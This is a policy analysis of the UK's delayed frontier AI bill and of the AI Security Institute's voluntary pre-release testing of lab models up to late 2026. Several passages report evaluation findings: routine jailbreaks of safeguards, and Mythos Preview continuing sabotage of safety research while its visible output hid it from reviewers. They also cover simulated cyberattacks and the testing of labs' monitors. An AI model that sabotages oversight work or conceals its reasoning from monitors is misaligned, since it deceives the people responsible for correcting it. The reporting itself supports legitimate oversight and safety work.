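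She did not discuss the frontier bill, but the reorganisation probably made it harder to draft. Before the government's specialist lawyers can write a bill, policy officials have to decide what it should do and send them detailed instructions. Officials working on AI would have to clear those instructions with colleagues on digital and science policy, who had been in the same department until July 2026 and now answered to other ministers. A delay at this stage would fit the Guardian's report that work on compulsory testing had lapsed by September. However, the reorganisation also helped supporters of a bill by giving the AI minister a seat in Cabinet and putting the Institute close to the Prime Minister. It happened two years after the first missed opportunity, so it can explain only the last few months of delay.

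### Deciding which models to cover

A law on frontier AI has to define the term. The usual method is to count the floating-point operations, or basic calculations, used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ of them. Biden's order set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

A legal threshold based on a fixed amount of computing power would soon go out of date. *From Turing to Tomorrow* cites an estimate that the computing power used for the most advanced models grows about fourfold a year, or tenfold in about 20 months. A threshold set just below today's leading models would therefore cover many smaller companies' models two years later, although Labour had promised to regulate only a "handful" of companies.

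A threshold that counts only the computation used in training can also miss capable models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that developers were improving their systems by having them do more computation while answering a question. He also argued that even the word "model" might prove too narrow if more of the risk came from "systems" and "agents" built around one.

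These are real problems for whoever drafts the bill, but there is almost no evidence that they delayed it. No minister has publicly blamed the definition for a postponement. The closest evidence is the unnamed Labour source's remark that there were "no hard proposals", which could refer to many other things.

There were also ways to solve the definition problem. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests a threshold that moves with the most heavily trained model of the day, combined with other measures such as the number of users or the presence of dangerous capabilities. The EU lets its Commission designate a model directly, and a British Act could leave the numbers to secondary legislation. Governments normally choose among such options by publishing them for comment, but the UK government never did, as Holmes (2026) complained in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*. If the definition had been the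 main obstacle, ministers would have had a strong reason to hold that consultation.

### The belief that voluntary testing worked

Ministers of both parties have said publicly that voluntary testing was working. Sunak's government listed doubts about the labs' cooperation among its conditions for legislating. Kyle called the voluntary agreement a good code. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that he had seen no reason to redesign the Institute.

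He made the argument most fully to the Business and Trade Committee in July. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had obtained access to unreleased models by passing a law. He said Britain was the only other country whose government was testing the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and that it had gained this access through its expertise. He did not rule out legislating eventually, but he asked why Britain should switch from a method that was working.

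Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, replied that the results were incomplete. He said the Institute had been unable to verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that a compressed schedule had produced only interim findings on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed this and offered the committee further details, but he also described Britain's access as "very tenuous". Both men thought the arrangement was fragile. Narayan worried that changing the method could lose the access, while Maynard worried that nothing guaranteed it.

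The belief that the labs were cooperating made it easier to put the bill off for another session, because waiting did no visible harm. Ministers would have had to act if they had thought the labs were refusing to cooperate. The belief did not make delay inevitable, since Kyle had shared it when he promised a bill in 2024.

### The case for waiting, and the replies

Beyond these specific causes, ministers have argued since 2023 that rules written too early would date quickly or drive investment away. Sunak's white paper of March 2023 called specific regulation of large models "premature" and warned that it could stifle innovation and slow the adoption of AI. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in 2026 that "static forms of regulation" might not suit where the technology was going. In a written answer that January (available through Hansard), he said that the "vast majority" of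 AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. That leaves room to treat a few frontier models separately, which was all that Labour's manifesto had proposed.

MPs objected to the delay from the start. Greg Clark, the Conservative who then chaired the Commons science committee, expressed "disappointment" when the King's Speech of November 2023 contained no AI bill, and warned that Britain could fall behind, according to Research Professional News' *Government official admits there will be no AI bill*. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, accepted in 2024 that hasty rules could become obsolete, but argued that waiting would let harms continue, let other countries set the terms, and leave businesses unsure what rules to expect. A year later, City AM quoted a critic who also said that "businesses want certainty, and that is what the EU has provided."

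Supporters of regulation also argue that it can help growth by making people more willing to use AI. A national survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 72% of people would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly argued that AI would not deliver its estimated economic benefits without public trust. It cited estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The committee agreed with ministers that regulation would have to become more flexible.

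Another criticism is that ministers had not done the groundwork for their own position. In 2023 the Commons science committee asked for an analysis of the gaps in existing AI regulation. When Onwurah asked Narayan about it in February 2026, he said he had not seen a single review covering the whole of AI. He said the government looked for gaps harm by harm, and gave the example of chatbots that fell outside the Online Safety Act. That method works better for harms people have already suffered than for the dangers the Institute tests for, such as help with a biological weapon, where the aim is to act before anyone is hurt. At the same hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti pointed out that Britain approves medicines before sale and has no equivalent for AI, though Narayan thought AI was more like the internet.

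In the debate recorded in Hansard's *AI Regulation Bill*, one peer proposed that both Houses set up a committee to take evidence on an AI bill, which could reduce the risk of writing bad rules early. The peer had served on a similar committee that examined the Communications Act 2003. Ministers could have published a draft bill for such a committee at any time since 2024 without committing themselves to the final text.

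The argument that a law would soon be outdated is strongest against detailed technical standards. A simple duty to give the Institute access to new models before release would become outdated much more slowly, provided ministers could update the list of models it covered. The investment argument also has a weakness, because the companies concerned have had obligations under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, and a British law with similar requirements would add little to their costs.

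### Which causes mattered most?

The table lists the causes in order of importance. This order is a judgement, because the discussions that would settle it are not public.

| Cause | Evidence that it delayed the bill | Delays it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and investment | Priority on the record; link to the bill from unnamed sources and inference | All five |
| Belief in voluntary testing | Ministers' own statements | All five, though it did not stop Kyle promising a bill |
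| Alignment with Washington | Unnamed sources | February 2025; probably June 2025 |
| Copyright | Dispute on the record; link to the bill from unnamed sources | June 2025 and May 2026 |
| Changes of minister and department | Changes on the record; effect inferred | May 2026 in part; autumn 2026 |
| Difficulty of defining the models | Inference | Possibly February 2025 |

Of the reasons for the delay, only the pursuit of growth and the belief in voluntary testing were present throughout. Growth mattered more because it gave ministers a reason to avoid the bill, while voluntary testing only made avoiding it easier. The pursuit of growth also explains much of Washington's influence, since ministers reportedly feared that upsetting the White House would mean losing American companies and their money.

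Both conditions already existed when Kyle promised a bill in November 2024, so neither can explain why the plan fell apart within three months. The biggest change during those months was Trump's return to office, which is why alignment with Washington ranks third despite the weak sourcing. Copyright then extended the delay from months to more than a year. The abolition of DSIT affected only the final delay, and by then Burnham's ministers had inherited a plan their predecessors had already dropped.

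## What access did the labs give while no law required it?

Between November 2023 and August 2026, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each let the Institute test some of their models before release. Nothing published shows that Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer did the same. Even these three labs released some models without prior testing by the Institute, or gave it a version that differed from the public one. Ministers described this voluntary testing as working while they put off the bill.

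### A slow start in 2024

The AI Security Institute reported on 5 February 2024 that it had begun testing models before deployment. That month China Daily relayed a Financial Times story in which people close to the companies pointed out that no law required the companies to change or delay a product because of the Institute's tests. They also wanted the Institute to work faster. Ian Hogarth, its chair, replied that the companies had agreed to let governments test models before release and that the Institute was "putting that into practice".

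On 17 April, Greg Clark, the chair of the Commons science committee, asked a minister whether the Institute had had access to the new models that leading developers were about to release. He also asked whether the developers had made the changes requested of them (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024).

Later that month Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the Institute a model before deployment. According to a summary of the story in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared theirs, and Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without such a test. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told it that companies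 could not jump through hoops in every country and that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute.

The AI Security Institute said in May that it had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies and had tested "a frontier model before it was deployed". That is one model in about six months, which fits Politico's story. The model was probably a version of Google's Gemini, though the Institute did not name it. The detailed results it published that month came from models that anyone could already use.

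In its report of 28 May, Greg Clark's committee said that a lack of access, "if true", would undermine the Institute's mission, according to Computer Weekly. Rowe's *MPs on AI* notes that the MPs asked the next government to name any developer that had refused and to report its justification. The government's response, published on 10 January 2025 in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *1st Special Report* (2025), named no developer. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, ministers said the Institute was working with several developers but that many of the details were commercially sensitive. They also said they would put the Institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its role in leading "voluntary collaboration", which suggests that the law would have established the Institute but left the labs to decide on access.

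By then the labs had become more forthcoming. Anthropic announced in June 2024 that the Institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with its American counterpart. In September OpenAI said it had given both institutes early access to a research version of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

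The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access to them. Late that year they published two reports, which are still among the fullest public descriptions of how the Institute tests an unreleased model.

The first covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported having "a limited period of access" but did not give its length. Their staff first ran trial versions of the tests on practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that might make the model seem weaker than it was. They then adjusted their prompts and software and ran the full set of tests.

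In many of the tests, the model acted as an agent. The testers' software sent it a task and a list of tools. Each time the model proposed a command, the software ran it on an isolated computer and returned the result, until the model finished or ran out of steps.

The institutes examined four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. Both found that they could routinely get round the versions of the safeguards they tested with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a summary by the American institute's parent body, described this as consistent with earlier research on other systems. The UK Institute did not make its biology findings public.

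OpenAI released o1 next, on 5 December. This time the two institutes tested three areas and left out safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explained that the version they tested lacked the full set of protections OpenAI planned for the public one. This version also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers wrote extra software to help it recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. Overall, they found that o1 performed about as well as the models they compared it with, but was somewhat better at cryptography puzzles.

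The UK Institute scored the two models as follows. Each comparison column gives the best score among the other models in that exercise.

| Task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| Software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The o1 cyber score comes from the technical report and counts every task the model solved at least once in ten attempts. NIST's public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives 36% instead and doesn't explain the difference. The institutes cautioned that small gaps between models could fall within the margin of error.

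Both labs received the findings before release. The public did not see the Claude results until 19 November or the o1 results until 18 December, when people were already using the models. Neither summary mentions any change a lab made in response. The institutes called their findings preliminary and told readers not to treat them as a sign that either model was safe to release. They said they could have drawn firmer conclusions with more time and resources.

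### What the memoranda promise

From February 2025 the government signed a series of published, non-binding memoranda of understanding with AI companies, setting out how the two sides intended to work together. Most of the text concerns public services, investment and research, and the passages on the Institute are short.

- Anthropic, February 2025. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agreed to "continue their research collaboration" with the Institute on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems.
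- Cohere, a Canadian developer, June 2025. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) provides that joint work "may include exploring research collaborations" with the Institute.
- OpenAI, July 2025. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the existing partnership may grow to include "a new technical information sharing programme".
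- Google DeepMind, December 2025. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) has the company "providing AISI with priority technical access to its frontier models". It runs for 36 months.

All four memoranda state that they are voluntary and "not legally binding". Only Google DeepMind's includes a commitment to give the Institute access to models, and it does not specify access before release. A lab could withhold every new model until launch day without contradicting the text. Beaumont (2025), the Institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the memoranda "all include commitments to work with AISI", but some of the passages begin with "may include", which is weaker than a commitment.

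Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all shared unreleased models before signing a memorandum, so the memoranda did not create the access. In their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two institutes referred to separate "agreements with leading AI companies", and each memorandum leaves any binding agreements unchanged. Any written terms on how long a test should last or which version a lab should supply are probably in separate agreements like these, which the government has not published.

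Google DeepMind also signed a second memorandum, a research agreement directly with the Institute. Isaac and Larter (2025) announced it in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, saying the company would share proprietary models, data and ideas, and that the two teams would publish together. They planned to study how to monitor a model's written reasoning, how chatbots affect people's wellbeing, and what AI might do to the labour market. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* described the partnership as building on two years of model testing.

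Fortune (2025) raised the concern that such closeness could make the Institute less objective about Google's models. The concern is reasonable, because the Institute can see an unreleased Gemini model only if Google allows it, and it now writes papers with the people who make that decision. There is no public evidence that the Institute has softened a finding. But it publishes few findings about individual Google models, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if it had.

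In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, published in May 2026, Microsoft also announced agreements with CAISI and the Institute that included work to test its frontier models. The agreement with the Institute covers research on how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, and on how people interact with chatbots in sensitive situations. Microsoft did not say that the Institute would see its models before release.

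### How many models, and when?

The Institute's published count of models tested rose from 16 in November 2024 (Ilott and Leung, *Our First Year*) to more than 30 by December 2025 (Beaumont). Ilott and Leung, then the Institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote a week after Peter Kyle had promised a bill. They called a statutory footing "a critical step" towards giving the Institute the power and independence it needed.

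These totals combine tests before release with tests of models that anyone could buy or download, though they are often quoted as evidence of access. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on that testing, covered models released from 2022 onwards. The Institute did not exist until November 2023, so it cannot have tested the oldest of them before release. It has never said how many of the 30 models it tested before release.

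In November 2025 the AI Security Institute described an experiment on three Anthropic models. Each model played the role of a research assistant inside an AI lab, and testers watched for attempts to sabotage safety work. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 were already public, but the third model was a "pre-release snapshot" of Opus 4.5, a version saved before launch.

The fuller write-up, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), added OpenAI's GPT-5. It reports that the testers could read the full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, for the Anthropic models but not for GPT-5.

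In April 2026, the Institute ran 297 scenarios on Anthropic's models, including pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. No model began sabotaging research on its own. The testers then gave the models a half-finished act of sabotage to see whether they would continue it, and Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time. In 65% of those cases, its reasoning discussed the sabotage while its visible output presented the work as harmless, according to UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. Testers who saw only the output would have had much more trouble detecting the sabotage. The models could also tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better than they would in real use.

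The Institute also tested Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The Institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours for the same attack. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

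The Institute did not say whether these cyber tests began before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. The date matters less than usual because Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected organisations, so the Institute could test it at a stage that was neither clearly before nor clearly after release. The Decoder reported in May that the Institute had tested a newer version, which completed a second simulation, this one of an attack on an industrial control system.

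OpenAI's cooperation since o1 has been most visible in work on safeguards. In September 2025 the company said it had given the Institute versions of its models that did not refuse requests, and access to the reasoning of the automated monitors that detect misuse. Beaumont wrote that tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, and that the Institute had worked with developers to fix weaknesses. This is some of the best evidence that voluntary access made models safer. By July 2026 the Institute was also attacking the monitors that labs use internally.

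The Institute also published cyber results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of the multi-step attack simulations. In July, Charlie Maynard told Narayan that the Institute had been unable to verify the model's final safeguards.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind had been the most cooperative lab in early 2024, but a year later it drew the main public complaint about access. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without the model card (a document on a model's capabilities and safety tests) that usually accompanies a release. Google had given the Institute earlier versions of Gemini, but when Fortune (2025) asked in April whether the British or American institute had tested 2.5 Pro, a Google spokesperson's statement did not address the question.

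Google then published a short model card. On 28 April it added a 17-page document that mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them, as TIME later reported. When an MP asked about Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments, the minister Feryal Clark replied on 7 July that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

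In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter to Google. They called the late report a "failure to honour" the company's Seoul commitments and "a troubling breach of trust" (Fortune, 2025). They also objected that the first model card contained almost nothing on outside testing, and that Google would not confirm whether the Institute had taken part.

Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its public commitments. It then told TIME that it had shared the model with the Institute and with the private testers Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But the Institute received the model only after its release on 25 March.

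The parliamentarians had a good case on transparency. Google had promised at Seoul to report publicly on its safety work, but it took more than a month to publish the details for a model that people were already using. Their case on access is weaker if it rests on the Seoul commitments, which did not require government testing. The Bletchley understanding is more relevant. Google did not do what was envisaged there, but the understanding had no precise terms that Google could have broken.

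Establishing when the Institute had received one model took five months, a campaign by parliamentarians and questions from two magazines. Google's later statement that it had worked with the Institute since November 2023 "to test our most capable models" is consistent with this episode, because it gives no dates for the tests.

### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

The Institute has publicly tested one of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 405B. It ran the test with its American and Singaporean counterparts in October and November 2024, after Meta had released the model in July, and NIST published an account. The three institutes wanted to learn how to run a test together and used well-known public benchmarks, so the exercise revealed little about the model's dangers.

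Meta released Llama's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download, so the Institute could easily test the model after release without permission. Releasing the weights also made testing beforehand more valuable, because a company can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

The Institute's tests of Chinese models are also not evidence of cooperation by the developers, because the models can be downloaded. In July 2026 it reported with CAISI that Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. In another study that month it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. These findings are useful to a government trying to work out how soon dangerous abilities will be freely available.

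There is even less public evidence of access to xAI's models. Like Meta, xAI signed the Seoul commitments, but it has no published memorandum with the UK. None of the headlines and summaries in the Institute's list of posts up to August 2026 mentions the company or its chatbot, Grok. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had provided Gemini 3 before release and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. According to Hansard, Narayan answered that the government did not give "a running commentary" on which models it could access. In July, when he listed for MPs the labs whose closed models Britain tested before release, he did not name xAI or Meta.

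The table covers models that the labs, the Institute or the press have named. It is likely to be incomplete.

| Developer | Tested before release | Tested after release, or at an unclear date | Published memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A model in early 2024, according to press reports; Gemini 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | December 2025 |
| Anthropic | Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Opus 4.5; Mythos Preview; Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.1; Sonnet 4.5; later version of Mythos Preview | February 2025 |
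| OpenAI | o1, including an early research version | GPT-5 (sabotage tests); GPT-5.5 | July 2025 |
| Microsoft | None known | None known | None, but a testing agreement in May 2026 |
| Cohere | None known | None known | June 2025 |
| Meta | None known | Llama 3.1 405B | None |
| xAI | None known | None known | None |
| Chinese developers | None known | Kimi K3; GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4-Pro | None |

### Refusals, short tests and restricted versions

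A cell in that table may be empty because the lab refused access, because the Institute did not ask for it, or because the Institute tested the model and published nothing.

 

According to UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, most results stayed within government and the companies until December 2025. Some of that secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how to defeat a model's biological safeguards would help people who want to misuse the model. But ministers have also withheld, on commercial grounds, whether a lab supplied a model, and the risk of misuse does not justify that.

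Ministers have not been consistent about naming the models the Institute tests. Narayan declined to give a running commentary, but nine months later he told Parliament that the Institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon, so ministers can evidently name a model when they have good news about access. On 3 December 2026 a Foreign Office minister said the Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", in an answer published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). This statement could be true whether the Institute tested most of those models or only a few.

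The length of the tests is just as hard to establish. The two joint reports of 2024 mention a limited period but don't give the number of days. Maynard complained that the schedule for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was compressed, which Narayan disputed. Public claims like this about a particular test are rare. A lab that gave the Institute every model two days before launch could truthfully say that it had provided pre-deployment access.

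Outsiders know about restricted versions only because the testers sometimes disclosed them, as with o1's missing protections and GPT-5's hidden reasoning. Some differences between the tested and released versions are unavoidable, since a lab keeps changing a model until shortly before launch. But testers who examine an early version may miss abilities that later training adds, and they cannot confirm that the final safeguards work.

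Refusals are the hardest to trace because neither side has much reason to announce one. The lab would look careless, and the Institute would risk its relationship with a company it cannot compel to give access. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the news came from people who spoke to the Financial Times, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

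## What happened when new models were withheld in September 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the Institute test it first. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the Institute until American officials had tested them. The US government reversed the request in October, and British ministers said testing would continue, but neither government published any terms. American pressure probably explains much of Anthropic's decision, though the available accounts do not establish that the request came before the release.

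### American controls over the summer

The US government had already restricted who could use Anthropic's models. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited national security and ordered the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Anthropic cut off every customer to avoid the difficulty of blocking only foreign nationals. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a reported jailbreak was. The government later lifted the restrictions.

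In July two people told CNBC that the Trump administration was now deciding which organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In the same story, a White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases.

By August the administration also had a testing framework, which it kept private. Fortune (2026) reported that developers could voluntarily give the government a new closed model for up to 30 days before release, in as close to its launch form as possible.

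### The release of Mythos 5.1

Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share an underlying model, but Anthropic made only Fable generally available. Mythos lets vetted researchers do sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology that Fable blocks. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, gives the launch date as 1 September.

Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes this passage and adds that Anthropic had developed one of its two access schemes, the one for life scientists, with the US government.

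This explained who could use the model but not why a government tester had to wait. A company can limit its customers to Americans and still let the Institute run tests. Ticong pointed out that Anthropic had done so with Mythos 5.

On 2 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared with Lutnick at a G20 meeting in North Carolina and called the administration's voluntary review of the forthcoming Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI released Astra the next day. Jones reported that the Institute tested it that week, but did not make clear whether the tests began before the release. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cyber capability, so the sensitivity of Mythos 5.1 cannot by itself explain why Anthropic kept it from the Institute.

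The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1, and other outlets picked up the story on 9 September. Jones and Kelly both called it the first time Anthropic had left the Institute out of testing. That can only be true of the period since Anthropic and the Institute began working together in 2024, because Politico had reported that Anthropic released Claude 3 that spring without the Institute testing it.

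The news alarmed British officials. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described a fear that reviews of frontier AI would become the "sole province of Washington". The Cabinet Office replied that the Institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but did not say whether the Institute had seen this model.

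Henry de Zoete, the Institute's director, acknowledged in a letter that the Institute had lacked access to Anthropic's model, Stan (2026) reported on 25 September in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. He thus confirmed on the record what the Financial Times had attributed to unnamed sources.

### What the Institute could still do

Google had given the Institute late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but once that model was public the Institute could have tested it without special permission. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations, so the Institute could not test it the same way. By 10 September neither Anthropic nor the Institute had disclosed whether British testers would get access later.

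The Institute could examine Fable 5.1 instead. But Fable's safeguards block the cyber and biology requests that matter most, so testers would first have to bypass them. If they failed, they would learn something about the safeguards but little about what Mythos could do for a user not subject to those safeguards.

Ticong describes the access the Institute had in earlier tests. In September 2025 Anthropic said that government researchers had worked with its systems at several stages of development, including versions it never released. They had also seen internal security information, early safeguards and data from its classifiers (automated filters for dangerous requests). Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings. Testers who get access only after release may find the same weaknesses, but people will already be using the model.

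Anthropic published results from its own simulations, in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The company warned that the figures did not predict behaviour in real use. The results suggest a large improvement but a rate that is still high, and an outside tester would want to check them before launch.

The Institute could not penalise Anthropic. It could complain to ministers, but they had no frontier AI law to use either. Anthropic had not clearly broken its published memorandum with the government, which promised only to continue a research collaboration. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, listed the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten critical gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety.

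### The request from the White House

Byrne wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, on 16 September about the government's approach to regulation. On 22 September Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published letters inviting Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to give evidence. One of its proposed questions was whether the law should require safety testing before release (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). Narayan (2026) replied to Byrne's letter on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration, but he did not offer a bill.

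Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the Institute until the US government had tested them. The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to the Reuters account in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior administration official told Politico that the reason was "because they're American companies".

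A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the following day. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far, citing Mythos 5.1. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. OpenAI's response to the request is unknown, as there is no comparable evidence that it withheld a model.

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) linked these launches to the White House's request that the companies wait, under a subheading that called this Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The article's evidence was Politico's report of the request, which does not establish that the companies waited. Neither company had answered Kelly's questions by the time of publication.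 Mythos 5.1 is therefore the only model that the Institute is known to have missed.

### Did the request come before the release?

Stan's account of the Politico story doesn't date the request. The strongest sign that it came before 1 September is the official's claim that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out." If that is accurate, the policy covered Mythos 5.1. But the official had some reason to present a controversial request as settled practice.

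Anthropic's own announcement also points to an early date. The company was already coordinating with the US government on launch day over which foreign partners could have the model. This shows that the US was involved in distribution by 1 September, but not that it gave a specific instruction about the Institute.

Dacombe (2026) wrote in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* on 18 September that British officials suspected the Institute's access now depended on the US government as well as on the companies' goodwill. If they only suspected this, then more than two weeks after the release the US government had probably still not told them about any request.

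The Institute's test of Astra is consistent with an early request. Astra had been through the American review, and the request, as Politico described it, concerned the order of testing. OpenAI could have completed that review first and then given the model to the Institute.

Mythos 5.1 is harder to explain by a rule about who tests first. Anthropic had launched the model and American organisations were using it, but the Institute still did not have it. Either the official American tests were unfinished at launch, or Washington wanted a say over who received the model as well as who tested it first. CNBC's July report supports the second explanation, as does Anthropic's promise to "expand access". Some American instruction or understanding probably preceded the release, but it may not have been the request that Politico reported.

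### Access restored in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give the Institute early access without getting into trouble with Washington, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

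The British government announced on 12 October that testing before release would continue. Narayan said the UK had worked closely with the US to keep its access. According to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), the Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change, while Narayan credited a recent AI summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Burnham had met Trump in New York on 22 September, but neither of Stan's articles connects that meeting to the reversal.

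In the announcement, ministers did not say whether American officials would still get access first, how long the Institute would have for testing, or whether it would now receive Mythos 5.1. If the American framework lets US officials hold a near-final model for up to 30 days before release, and the Institute has to wait for them to finish, it may have only a few days left, or none.

Narayan told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. Pressed on whether the arrangement would last, he said that anyone reliant on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In July, before anyone outside government knew of Anthropic's refusal, he had called Britain's access "very tenuous", and he still held that view after the new arrangement.

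The next day, MPs heard from the companies and the Institute at the same session. The witness list in the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) included Lord Booth-Smith for Anthropic and Tom Duff Gordon for OpenAI, followed by de Zoete on a later panel. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the session covered how the labs worked with the Institute. The committee made the session the start of a long-term inquiry.

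### Which models did the Institute test afterwards?

There is no public list of the models the Institute tested in October and November. Narayan told Parliament in October that the Institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Reports of the White House request did not name Google, so this test is little evidence of whether the Institute had regained access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

On 3 December Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the Institute had "strong relationships" with developers, including Anthropic, and continued to test the most capable models before deployment. He was answering David Reed, a Conservative MP, who had asked whether ministers had talked to the US about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, and about proposals to let the US government temporarily halt AI development. Elmore's reply, published by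 UK Parliament, named no models. He said that Britain engaged regularly with the US on AI, but did not say whether the two countries had discussed the pause.

Anthropic's letter to Byrne the next day was equally general. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, said Anthropic greatly valued its work with the Institute and looked forward to continuing it. The letter did not mention Mythos 5.1.

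### Company choice, American pressure or a missing law?

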